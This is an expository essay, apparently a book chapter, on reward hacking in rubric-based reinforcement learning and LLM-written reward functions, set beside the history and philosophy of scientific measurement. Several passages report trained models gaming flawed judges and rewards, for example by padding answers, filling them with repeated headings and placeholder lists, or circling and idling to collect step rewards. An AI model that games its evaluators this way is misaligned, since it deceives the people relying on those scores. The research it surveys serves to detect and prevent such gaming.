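Rubric training can go wrong because the judge marks criteria incorrectly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with one model as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the marking.

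When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose steeply while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

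The weaker judge gave about seven times as much incorrect credit as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited the answer with claims it didn't make, or accepted an answer on the right topic that lacked the required claim.

To study the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the better judge and compared its answers with those of the same model before rubric training, on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

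| Dimension | Before rubric training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

As in the nursemaid's elbow example, the likely explanation is that these rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list facts an answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it might mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

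The prompt for the judges without rubrics listed the first five dimensions in the table and included an instruction to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. It also tied the mark for factual correctness to the *number* of false claims. For a given question, answers that met more of the "include something" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. Part of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect longer answers. No doctors compared the two models' answers. The tripling in length doesn't depend on any judge, but it is much less certain that a patient would be worse off by a full point out of seven.

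Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They gave the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. It can show when the model has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not whether the rubric has a fault.

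### A stronger judge as the gold standard

Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked the same kind of failure throughout training. Every 20 steps, they tested their model on a separate benchmark and had two judges score the answers. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave what they call the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, gave the "gold" score.

On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

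They also say that the gold judge "is not ground truth", so they don't interpret the size of the gap between the scores. A gap of 40 points could mean that one judge is too lenient, the other too strict, or both. They interpret only the divergence, because a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises.

The argument also works for judges with fixed error rates. Let $q$ be the share of criteria that the answers really meet. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a fraction $a$ of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of the met ones. Its average score is

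$$J = a(1-q) + (1-b)q = a + (1-a-b)\,q.$$

As long as $a + b$ is less than 1, this score rises and falls with $q$. Two such judges may give very different scores, but their scores always move in the same direction. If one rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed during training.

The curves alone can't show which judge changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues accept that the gold judge may have become stricter in response to a new style of answer, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran up to the length limit. This makes the training judge the more likely cause of the divergence.

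The share of rubrics counted as exploited can depend heavily on the choice of gold judge. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model that checks whether an answer breaks its certificate. The share was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of the other models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, but all three worked from the same certificates, which weakens their agreement as evidence. An audit also found that some reference answers treated as honest left out things that the certificates require.

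### Dropping criteria at random

To slow the decline, Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly drop some of each rubric's criteria at every training step, usually 30% to 50%, but always keep at least three. All the answers in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

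Some rubrics state the same requirement in several ways, and a trick that exploits it still earns reward if any version remains. If each of three near-copies independently has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout therefore removes similar criteria as a group, which raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed on medical questions and rose by about two points on science questions, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak. An ordinary run stopped at its science peak would have scored 67.5%, well above the 57.4% late average, but finding that peak requires a gold judge.

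The standard is still the original rubric, as marked by the original judge. Rubric Dropout can reduce the reward for exploiting a flawed criterion, but it can't add a missing one. It would not help in the nursemaid's elbow example, because the padded answer wins with all four criteria and with any three of them.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for fixing rubrics that lack needed criteria. A language model tries to write a bad answer that still meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. A quality judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another agent then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new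 criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with known labels. Rubrics written directly from the question favoured the answer labelled better 70.1% of the time, and RubricArmor's did so 77.1% of the time. RubricArmor's rate was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing bad answers. Three small models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other generated rubrics.

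During the repairs, the quality judge sets the standard, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can pass into the rubric. In their main experiments, the same model is also used as the attacker, repairer and reviewer. If it can't detect that a medical claim is false, it is unlikely to use that claim in an attack, and the judge is unlikely to flag the claim if it does appear in one. The labelled pairs are a more independent check, although Chen, Chen and colleagues found that surface features predict some of the labels in two of the three benchmark suites.

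### Recovering what the rubric leaves out

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat questions into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. During ordinary training, the total reward kept rising while scores on the conciseness criteria fell. These criteria had little weight, so the model could fail them and still increase its total reward.

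Their first repair compares answers within each dimension separately and gives every dimension equal weight. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better version of Rubric Dropout. But equal weights can't help with a dimension the rubric doesn't cover.

For that, Xia and colleagues use a reward model, which learns from preferences between whole answers to give each answer a single score. Much of what it measures is already in the rubric, so they subtract the part that the rubric scores predict. With one rubric score $a$ and one preference score $p$, both standardised and with correlation $\rho$, what remains is

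$$u = \frac{p - \rho a}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.6 and that a padded answer has a rubric score of 1 and a preference score of −0.5, while a short answer has a rubric score of −1 and a preference score of 0.5. Adding the two scores gives the padded answer 0.5 and the short one −0.5, so the padded answer ranks higher. But an answer with a rubric score of 1 would be expected to have a preference score of about 0.6, so the padded answer's $u$ is −1.375. Adding $a$ and $u$ gives the padded answer −0.375 and the short one 0.375, so the short answer ranks higher.

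This method scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard, but training on the preference score alone scored 77.1, nearly 10 points more than training on the rubric alone. Most of the improvement over the ordinary rubric therefore came from the reward model, which scores whatever the rubric omits. The subtraction also keeps everything the rubric fails to predict, whether or not it is a real quality, so a reward model's bias towards confident prose would survive as easily as a preference for conciseness. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because they had no comparable ready-made reward models for medicine or science.

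## Circularity in measurement and how science handles it

Researchers test a rubric by having a stronger judge mark the same answers, and they test judges against human labels. The labels need testing too, since a program that can't understand the answers can predict many of the labels from surface features. Every measure needs another to check it, a problem called the measurement regress. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, because they had no reliable thermometer to check the others against.

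### Choosing a liquid for a thermometer

To make a thermometer, you can seal some liquid in a glass tube, mark its height in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. Hasok Chang calls the difficulty of testing that assumption the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means relating to laws. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his 2004 book of the same name, sets it out in four steps:

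1. We want to measure a quantity $X$, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe $X$ directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, $Y$, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference requires a law, $X = f(Y)$.
4. To discover or test $f$ by experiment, we would need values of both $X$ and $Y$, but we have no values of $X$ until we know $f$.

The choice of liquid makes a real difference. Each row of the table shows three thermometers at the same temperature.

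| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. In between, at most one of the three liquids can be expanding evenly, and the readings don't show which, if any.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc mixed water to test which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so mixing equal amounts at those two temperatures should give 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

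But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected this, and his theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. A rival theory, set out in a textbook by René-Just Haüy, implied that they were cooler. Settling the matter required measuring how much heat it takes to warm water by one degree at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer.

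In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by setting aside the question of which type of thermometer was right. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he changed something that shouldn't matter. Such agreement is called comparability. Mercury thermometers lacked it at high temperatures, because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers, which infer temperature from the pressure of trapped air, did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340°C, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other.

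The test requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object can't have two temperatures at once. Hasok Chang admits that neither logic nor experience can prove even this. Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't show that a type is right, since two types might each be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, adds that Regnault could always have thought of another condition to vary. At some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

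Regnault's air thermometers also contained some air in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited. This apparent circularity did little harm because the tubes held so little air that a small error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and mercury was fairly reliable at the moderate temperatures there.

### Choosing a standard by convention

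The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly. He argued that until people choose a standard liquid, it means nothing to say that the step from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the step from 70 to 80. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about length. We assume that a measuring rod stays the same length when we move it, but no experiment can test this, because nobody could detect a force that stretched everything equally. Reichenbach treated the assumption as a rule for using the words "equal length", which is neither true nor false.

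This view, called conventionalism, ends the regress because nobody has to test a rule. It also avoids some of operationalism's problems, since the rule links a concept to a procedure but is not meant to give the concept's whole meaning.

Tal objects that conventionalism makes the choice of standard look more arbitrary than it was. Physicists chose air thermometers based on detailed experiments testing which thermometers gave reproducible readings. They have also kept improving their standards, which is hard to explain if each one is only a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports a related objection from realists, who think measurement estimates something that exists independently of our methods. Realists argue that if quantities had no real values apart from the chosen procedure, it would be unclear what scientists mean by "error" or why they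 work so hard to reduce it.

### Starting from an imperfect measure

Hasok Chang's alternative, epistemic iteration, lets scientists begin with a measure they know to be imperfect. People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that liquids tend to expand when things feel hotter, and used this to build simple devices that showed which of two things was warmer. They had to trust touch to some extent to build the devices, but could then use them to correct it. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but the devices show that it is colder.

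The NYU notes on *Inventing Temperature* give an example based on a problem of Daniel Fahrenheit's. He wanted to know the temperature that two fluids reach when mixed, but the mixing vessel also warmed or cooled the mixture. The vessel would have no effect if it started at the temperature of the mixture, but that was what he wanted to measure. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat.

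To see why this works, suppose that the mixture would reach temperature $T$ without the vessel's influence, and that the vessel accounts for a fraction $w$ of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at $v_n$, the mixture settles at

$$v_{n+1} = (1-w)\,T + w\,v_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{n+1} - T = w\,(v_n - T).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the error by $w$. If $T$ is 60°C, $w$ is 0.2 and the vessel starts at 55°C, the results are 59, 59.8 and 59.96, so a bad first guess hardly matters. But if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the readings approach 62 just as smoothly. Repetition removes the error from the vessel, but it can't remove an error that is the same in every round.

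Other instruments can help with that. In the 19th century, Claude Pouillet set out to find the freezing point of mercury by measuring the temperature of a very cold paste with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers. The results were all close to −40°C. None of the instruments was fully trustworthy, but their agreement gave some reason to trust each of them.

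Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Problem of Coordination* (2008) that measurement always depends on something people already accept. Reichenbach wanted to link the equations of physics to real objects, much as you might pair the points in two sets. But you can't pair two sets until you have identified the members of both. If equal lengths are whatever the same rigid rod fits, you need to know which rods are rigid, and it is hard to explain rigidity without mentioning length. Van Fraassen concludes that nobody can answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" separately. People refine both answers together, which seems unjustified only if you insist on starting without presuppositions.

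The drawback is that agreement replaces truth as the test of a measure. Hasok Chang accepts this. He thinks progress we can assess "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", because we have no access to the truth apart from our measurements. He judges progress by features such as accuracy, consistency and scope. But measures can become more consistent with each other while sharing an error that nobody would detect.

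### Clocks that check one another

Timekeepers rely on agreement between instruments every day. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the world's standard time, and IEEE's *Time measurement* puts the number of atomic clocks behind it at roughly 450, in 80 laboratories. No single clock is the standard. The international bureau of weights and measures, BIPM, first calculates a weighted average of them all:

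$$\text{average}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,[h_i(t) + h'_i(t)], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the reading of clock $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $h'_i(t)$ is a correction based on how the clock is expected to behave.

Tal studied how the bureau weighted the clocks. Those that had stayed close to earlier calculations of UTC counted for more, so the clocks that set the standard were those that had agreed with it. He concludes that the stability of UTC is real empirical knowledge, but primarily about how instruments behave. He also thinks it is a mistake to divide that stability into a part due to nature and a part due to people.

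The International Association of Geodesy reports that since January 2014 the weights have depended on how predictable a clock is instead of how stable. A clock whose rate changes steadily used to lose weight but can now keep it, because the calculation can allow for the change.

The same report shows the limits of mutual agreement. Before 2011, the average of the hundreds of clocks was drifting relative to a few primary standards, which are clocks that measure the second as directly as possible from caesium atoms. A better model of the clocks' behaviour removed the drift. Comparing the clocks only with their own average would not have revealed it.

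### Counting particles in different ways

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that measurement involves these circles but argues that it can still reveal facts that don't depend on us. His main example is Avogadro's number, $N_A$, the number of particles in a mole. Early in the 20th century, physicists estimated it by very different methods.

Jean Perrin watched tiny grains jiggle in a liquid as molecules bumped into them, and used Einstein's theory of this jiggling, called Brownian motion, to work out how many molecules there were. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge $e$ of a single electron by watching charged drops of oil move through air. Chemists already knew the charge on a mole of electrons, called the Faraday constant $F$, so he could divide one by the other. With modern values, this gives

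$$N_A = \frac{F}{e} = \frac{96{,}485 \text{ coulombs per mole}}{1.602 \times 10^{-19} \text{ coulombs}} \approx 6.02 \times 10^{23} \text{ per mole}.$$

Perrin estimated Avogadro's number from Brownian motion, which was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment because it disturbed the drops. Other physicists estimated the number from the glow of hot objects and the blue of the sky, and got similar results.

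All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't use their agreement to prove that it does. But none of them assumes the value of $N_A$. A theory can be coherent without making separate experiments agree on a number, so coherence alone doesn't explain the agreement. Isaac explains it by proposing that the world contains "fixed points", stable features that successful measurements locate even if scientists later change their minds about what they have located.

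Perrin's and Millikan's methods are less independent than they look, because Einstein's theory of Brownian motion and Millikan's analysis both use Stokes's law for the drag on a small sphere. An error in that law could have affected both. But the estimates from hot objects and the sky don't depend on that law, so the argument still holds.

Isaac also emphasises precision. Early measurements by different methods often agreed only to within a factor of ten, but by 1911 Millikan had four significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had at least nine. People can often make a classification consistent by redrawing its boundaries, as astronomers did when they decided that Pluto wasn't a planet. Redefinition can't make measurements that are far apart agree, because the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone takes a measurement.

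This also gives him a reply to Tal. The bureau can choose how to weight its clocks, but the weights can't make the clocks run at similar rates, and the primary standards tie the result to the behaviour of caesium atoms.

Isaac's modest realism supports a value and its distance from other values, but it doesn't establish what the value measures.

### The experimenter's regress

The results agreed in Isaac's examples, but the sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying a case in which they didn't. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built a detector for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, describes a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum, with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Weber compared the signals from two bars in different places,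 because a wave should shake both. To estimate how many matches were due to chance, he also compared the records with one shifted in time.

In 1969 Weber reported about seven gravitational-wave signals a day. Most physicists were sceptical, because that many waves would carry away so much energy that the universe would soon burn itself out. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

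The six detectors counted against him only if they were good enough. A good detector finds the waves if they exist and finds nothing if they don't. So you need a good detector to find out whether the waves exist, but you need to know whether they exist to tell which detectors are good. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he explains that experiments depend on skill and unspoken know-how, so the only reliable sign that someone has done one properly is usually that it gave the right result. Scientists can't use that sign when they disagree about what the right result is. The physicists he interviewed relied instead on things like a researcher's reputation, personality and university.

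The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, and *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) is one of his replies. His main argument is about calibration, which means testing an instrument on a signal of known size. Some of Weber's critics calibrated their bars with small electrical pulses and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. As Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin thinks physicists can judge a calibration on its merits without first deciding how to interpret the disputed results, which would break the circle.

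Another check is to use an instrument that works on a different principle. Franklin and his colleagues gave the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, so the test looks circular, but a researcher can first calibrate the thermometer against one that uses the pressure of a gas at constant volume.

Collins answers that calibration did not have to settle the dispute. The electrical pulse was a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and it is a fair test only if it affects the bar as a wave would. One physicist doubted this, because the pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it. He tried to calibrate his own detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins points out in *Paper 3* that Weber could have rejected that method too, because the pull of a nearby object isn't the same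 as a wave from space. Collins adds that he never claimed Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He thinks the calibration worked because physicists, including Weber, agreed to accept the pulse as a substitute.

Collins is right that Weber could have refused to accept the electrical pulse as a substitute for gravitational waves. One side can always continue an argument, but it may have to make much stranger claims to do so. Weber would have had to find a relevant difference between pulses and waves, and other physicists could then have looked for a better substitute, as the one with the rotating bar did. After enough refusals, he would have been claiming that the waves affected his detector but not equally sensitive ones, and that they resembled nothing anyone could produce in a laboratory.

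Perovic notes that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider calibrate some of its instruments while the experiment is running, and that calibration and measurement are closely connected there. Calibration is therefore less independent of the results than Franklin suggests, although Perovic doesn't think this revives the regress.

Later gravitational-wave experiments used much better surrogates, called blind injections. Organisers secretly added fake signals to the data, so the scientists had to analyse them as if they might be real. Collins found that the scientists still had to agree on assumptions that no calculation could prove. In September 2015 the detectors picked up a real wave, and within three days Collins believed in it. By then he had long given up trying to show that physical facts are social constructs. He avoids appealing to reality in his research because "it was true" is too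 easy an explanation of why scientists came to believe something. The regress explains how a dispute can last, but it gives no reason to think that gravitational waves don't exist.

### Model judges as instruments

When a model judges a robot, $X$ is how well the robot does what its designer intended and $Y$ is the judge's score. To test the judge, someone needs cases where they already know $X$. For research proposals, Baig and colleagues had only expert opinions. This is close to Collins's regress, since a good judge of proposals is one that picks the good ones, and the experts could be wrong about which ones are good.

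Most tasks are easier because they have some clear cases. Everyone agrees that a robot lying on the floor isn't running, just as everyone agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice. These cases can serve as the first reference points. Checking the judge on cases between them is harder, but each method scientists have used for this has a rough equivalent in reward design.

Regnault's method would be to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this by reordering clauses and changing the format of scientific claims, and their judges passed easily. When Qin and colleagues changed the model that checked answers against their certificates, the results changed a lot, as Regnault's did when he changed the glass. But a judge that approves everything would also pass this test, just as thermometers stuck at 20 would agree perfectly.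 Regnault didn't have to worry about this because he could see the mercury rise.

A planted flaw can serve as a surrogate signal for testing a judge. Examples include the scientific claims with "some" changed to "all" and the two humanoid policies that researchers scripted by hand to hop backwards and rock in place. Researchers could also copy the blind injections by mixing known failures into the videos that people or models rate, without telling them which ones. The objection to Weber's electrical pulse applies here too, because a judge may catch the flaws that people think of planting and miss the ones that training produces. Flaws collected from earlier training runs would be more like the ones a judge has to catch, much as the rotating bar was more like a gravitational wave than the pulse was.

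Convergence requires methods that depend on different assumptions. Two language models that watch the same video may well make the same mistakes, so they are more like two mercury thermometers than like Perrin and Millikan. A force sensor and a video differ more. But Isaac's argument applies only to measurements on a scale with meaningful distances, and he doesn't count sorting or ranking as measurement. A verdict of "pass" is sorting, and people can make such verdicts agree by changing what counts as a pass. Elo ratings do have meaningful distances, because a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. If two separate groups of people produced the same ratings, they would have found a stable fact, but one about which robots people choose.

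Researchers can also improve a judge in steps, by using it to train a model, looking for mistakes in the results and revising the judge's instructions. This can correct a poor first version, as in Fahrenheit's problem, but not a mistake that the person revising it also makes. Weighting a panel of judges by how well they agree, as timekeepers do with clocks, also fails to correct mistakes the judges share. Timekeepers can use caesium standards to detect a drift that their clocks share, but most judging tasks have no equivalent.

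### Where the comparison fails

A law such as $X = f(Y)$ is useful because it still holds after someone has tested it. When a thermometer measures water, the reading doesn't affect how the water behaves. But when a judge's score $Y$ is the reward for a model in training, training favours whatever raises $Y$, including behaviour for which the law fails.

Suppose a judge wrongly approves one odd gait, which turns up in one ordinary run in a thousand. A researcher who tests the judge on 200 ordinary runs has a chance of $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, of never seeing that gait, in which case the judge will seem reliable. Using a thermometer doesn't make its rare errors more common, but training a robot with this judge can. If the odd gait is easier to learn than proper running and earns as much reward, the robot may end up using it in every run.

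The weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments likewise became less reliable as training went on, so calibrating it only at the start would have missed much of the problem. Researchers can recalibrate later, but not with a test they also use to select models.

Temperature also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the science of well-being, argues that ethical considerations matter as much as reproducibility when researchers decide whether a measure of well-being is valid. Someone used to severe poverty might answer "very satisfied" every time a questionnaire asks how satisfied they are with their life. Whether that answer mismeasures their well-being depends on whether there is more to living well than being satisfied, and repeating the questionnaire can't settle that.

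According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexandrova accepts that construct validation is sound in principle. But she objects that researchers who measure happiness often avoid working out a theory of it and rely on what respondents believe, which turns validation into a technical exercise. She also thinks the relevant ethical considerations vary with context, so researchers have to deal with them case by case. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt similarly argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects for a single number to capture. They recommend several measures, chosen according to the purpose and the values involved.

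"A good medical answer" seems to be this kind of concept. A worried parent and a medical student may need different answers to the same question about a child's elbow. If a rubric uses the same weights for both, whoever set the weights has already chosen whose needs come first, and more consistent marking wouldn't improve that choice. Some parts of the standard work like temperature, though. Once people have agreed how hard a robot may press on a patient's arm, a force sensor can show whether it pressed harder.

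A realist could reply that what the designer wanted is also a fact that doesn't depend on the judge. This is convincing for the kettle task, because the designer surely wanted water in the bucket. It is less convincing for the running humanoid, where most of the students preferred the slower robot despite the instruction. Unlike a furnace's temperature, which exists before anyone builds a thermometer, a designer's preference between two gaits may not exist until both robots are running.

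## The prompt as the statement of the task

Someone who can't write a metric for a robot and has no time to watch videos of it can still describe in a sentence what it should do. Some systems for automated reward design take that sentence as the whole specification. A language model then has to turn it into numbers, many of which the sentence doesn't specify. This matters less in Eureka, which uses a separate metric to select rewards.

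### Filling in the numbers

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built an early system of this kind for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand. GPT-4 first expands the instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template, with blanks for details such as torso height. It then turns the description into code that sets the reward. A planner looks for the movements that score best and replans continually as the robot moves.

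The reward adds up how far the robot is from each target:

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\, r_i^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between a quantity and its target and $w_i$ is a weight. One instruction is to "stand upright on two back feet like a human". The prompt includes the fact that the torso is about 0.65 metres high in that position, and upright means a tilt of 90 degrees, or $\pi/2$ radians. With the system's default weights, the two main terms would be

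$$R = -1.0\,(h - 0.65)^2 - 0.6\,(\theta - \pi/2)^2.$$

On all fours, the robot's torso is level and 0.3 metres high, so the robot loses 0.12 for height and 1.48 for tilt. The tilt penalty is about twelve times the height penalty, and the instruction does not determine that ratio.

| Missing from the instruction | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Torso height and tilt, position of each foot | The researchers list them and GPT-4 picks |
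| Targets | How high to lift a paw | GPT-4 |
| Weights | 1.0 for torso height, 0.1 for sideways lean | The researchers set defaults, and GPT-4 can switch a term off |
| Side constraints | A penalty for moving a real robot's hand too fast | The researchers |

The researchers added the last item because the planner found movements that real hardware couldn't perform. Their prompt includes this instruction for the blanks: "If you are not sure about the value, just use your best judgement."

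The system could do 90% of 17 test tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. To report those figures, Yu and colleagues still had to set their own standard for success. For lifting an object to 0.5 metres, for example, they counted a run as a success if the object stayed above 0.4 metres for a second.

Without the template stage, GPT-4 often responded to "Open the drawer" with a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. That reward matches the task, but it is probably too sparse for the planner to work with. The model therefore has to supply both what the person wants and what will help the robot achieve it.

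Later systems dropped the template. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Eureka and another system, Text2Reward, have the model write the entire reward function as code, so it also chooses the form of each term. Some of these choices are serious. In *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs rewards for intensive care, such as for dosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. It picks the relevant measurements from a table of statistics, and doctors check its selection. It then writes a reward of the form

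$$R = \text{improvement in a health score} - \lambda \times \text{cost of the treatment}.$$

The code must specify how much each measurement counts, how quickly an old reading loses its value, and how much improvement justifies a harsher treatment. "Keep the patient alive" doesn't specify the last of these. Xu and colleagues warn of a "Pyrrhic Victory" in which an agent pursues survival through aggressive interventions. They use hospital records to select among the candidates, so their system doesn't rely on the wording alone.

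A designer can write more of this into the prompt. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) adds a separate description of how the agent should behave beyond completing the task. That helps with the constraints the designer thinks of.

LEARN-Opt, the method in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, relies more heavily on text. A language model derives both the reward functions and the metrics for comparing them from a description of the system and the goal, so a misunderstanding of the goal can end up in both. The average candidate fails, so LEARN-Opt needs several runs to find a good one.

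### Why one attempt often fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when a model writes a reward in one pass. Most of the 13 environments are small grid worlds where success takes several steps, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, adds rewards for progress to the sparse reward for finishing.

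The paper reports two common failures. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, finishing only about 5% of the time. In the other, the model misunderstood the programming interface, for example by confusing the codes for turning and moving. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to help.

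Flooding is a mistake about how rewards add up, like the one many of Booth and colleagues' participants made. In one case, the model had the task right but wrote a function that rewarded something else. The function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Before discounting, an agent that stands still with the key for 100 steps collects 1.0, four times the bonus for opening the door.

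To repair such functions, the researchers first train an agent for 500 attempts. If its average reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20% of the time, they send the model a warning about reward hacking, along with its old code and the results. The model can revise the function up to three times. The table shows how often agents succeeded after full training.

| Task | Sparse reward only | One pass | With refinement | Written by a person |
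|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement recovered nearly everything on DoorKey-8×8 and a lot on KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward.

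Much of the gain came from better instructions. The refinement prompt included a general list of mistakes to avoid, and the one-pass prompt did not. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same warnings and full documentation, the interface errors disappeared and refinement helped less. They tried three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences between refinement and one-pass generation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku on KeyCorridor, refinement lowered the average from 52% to 47%.

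The refinement loop also depends on a success signal from the environment. Two environments, for running and hopping, have no definition of success, so in every round the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Refinement can therefore correct a bad translation of the task when something other than the prompt shows whether the agent succeeded.

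### Saying the same thing in other words

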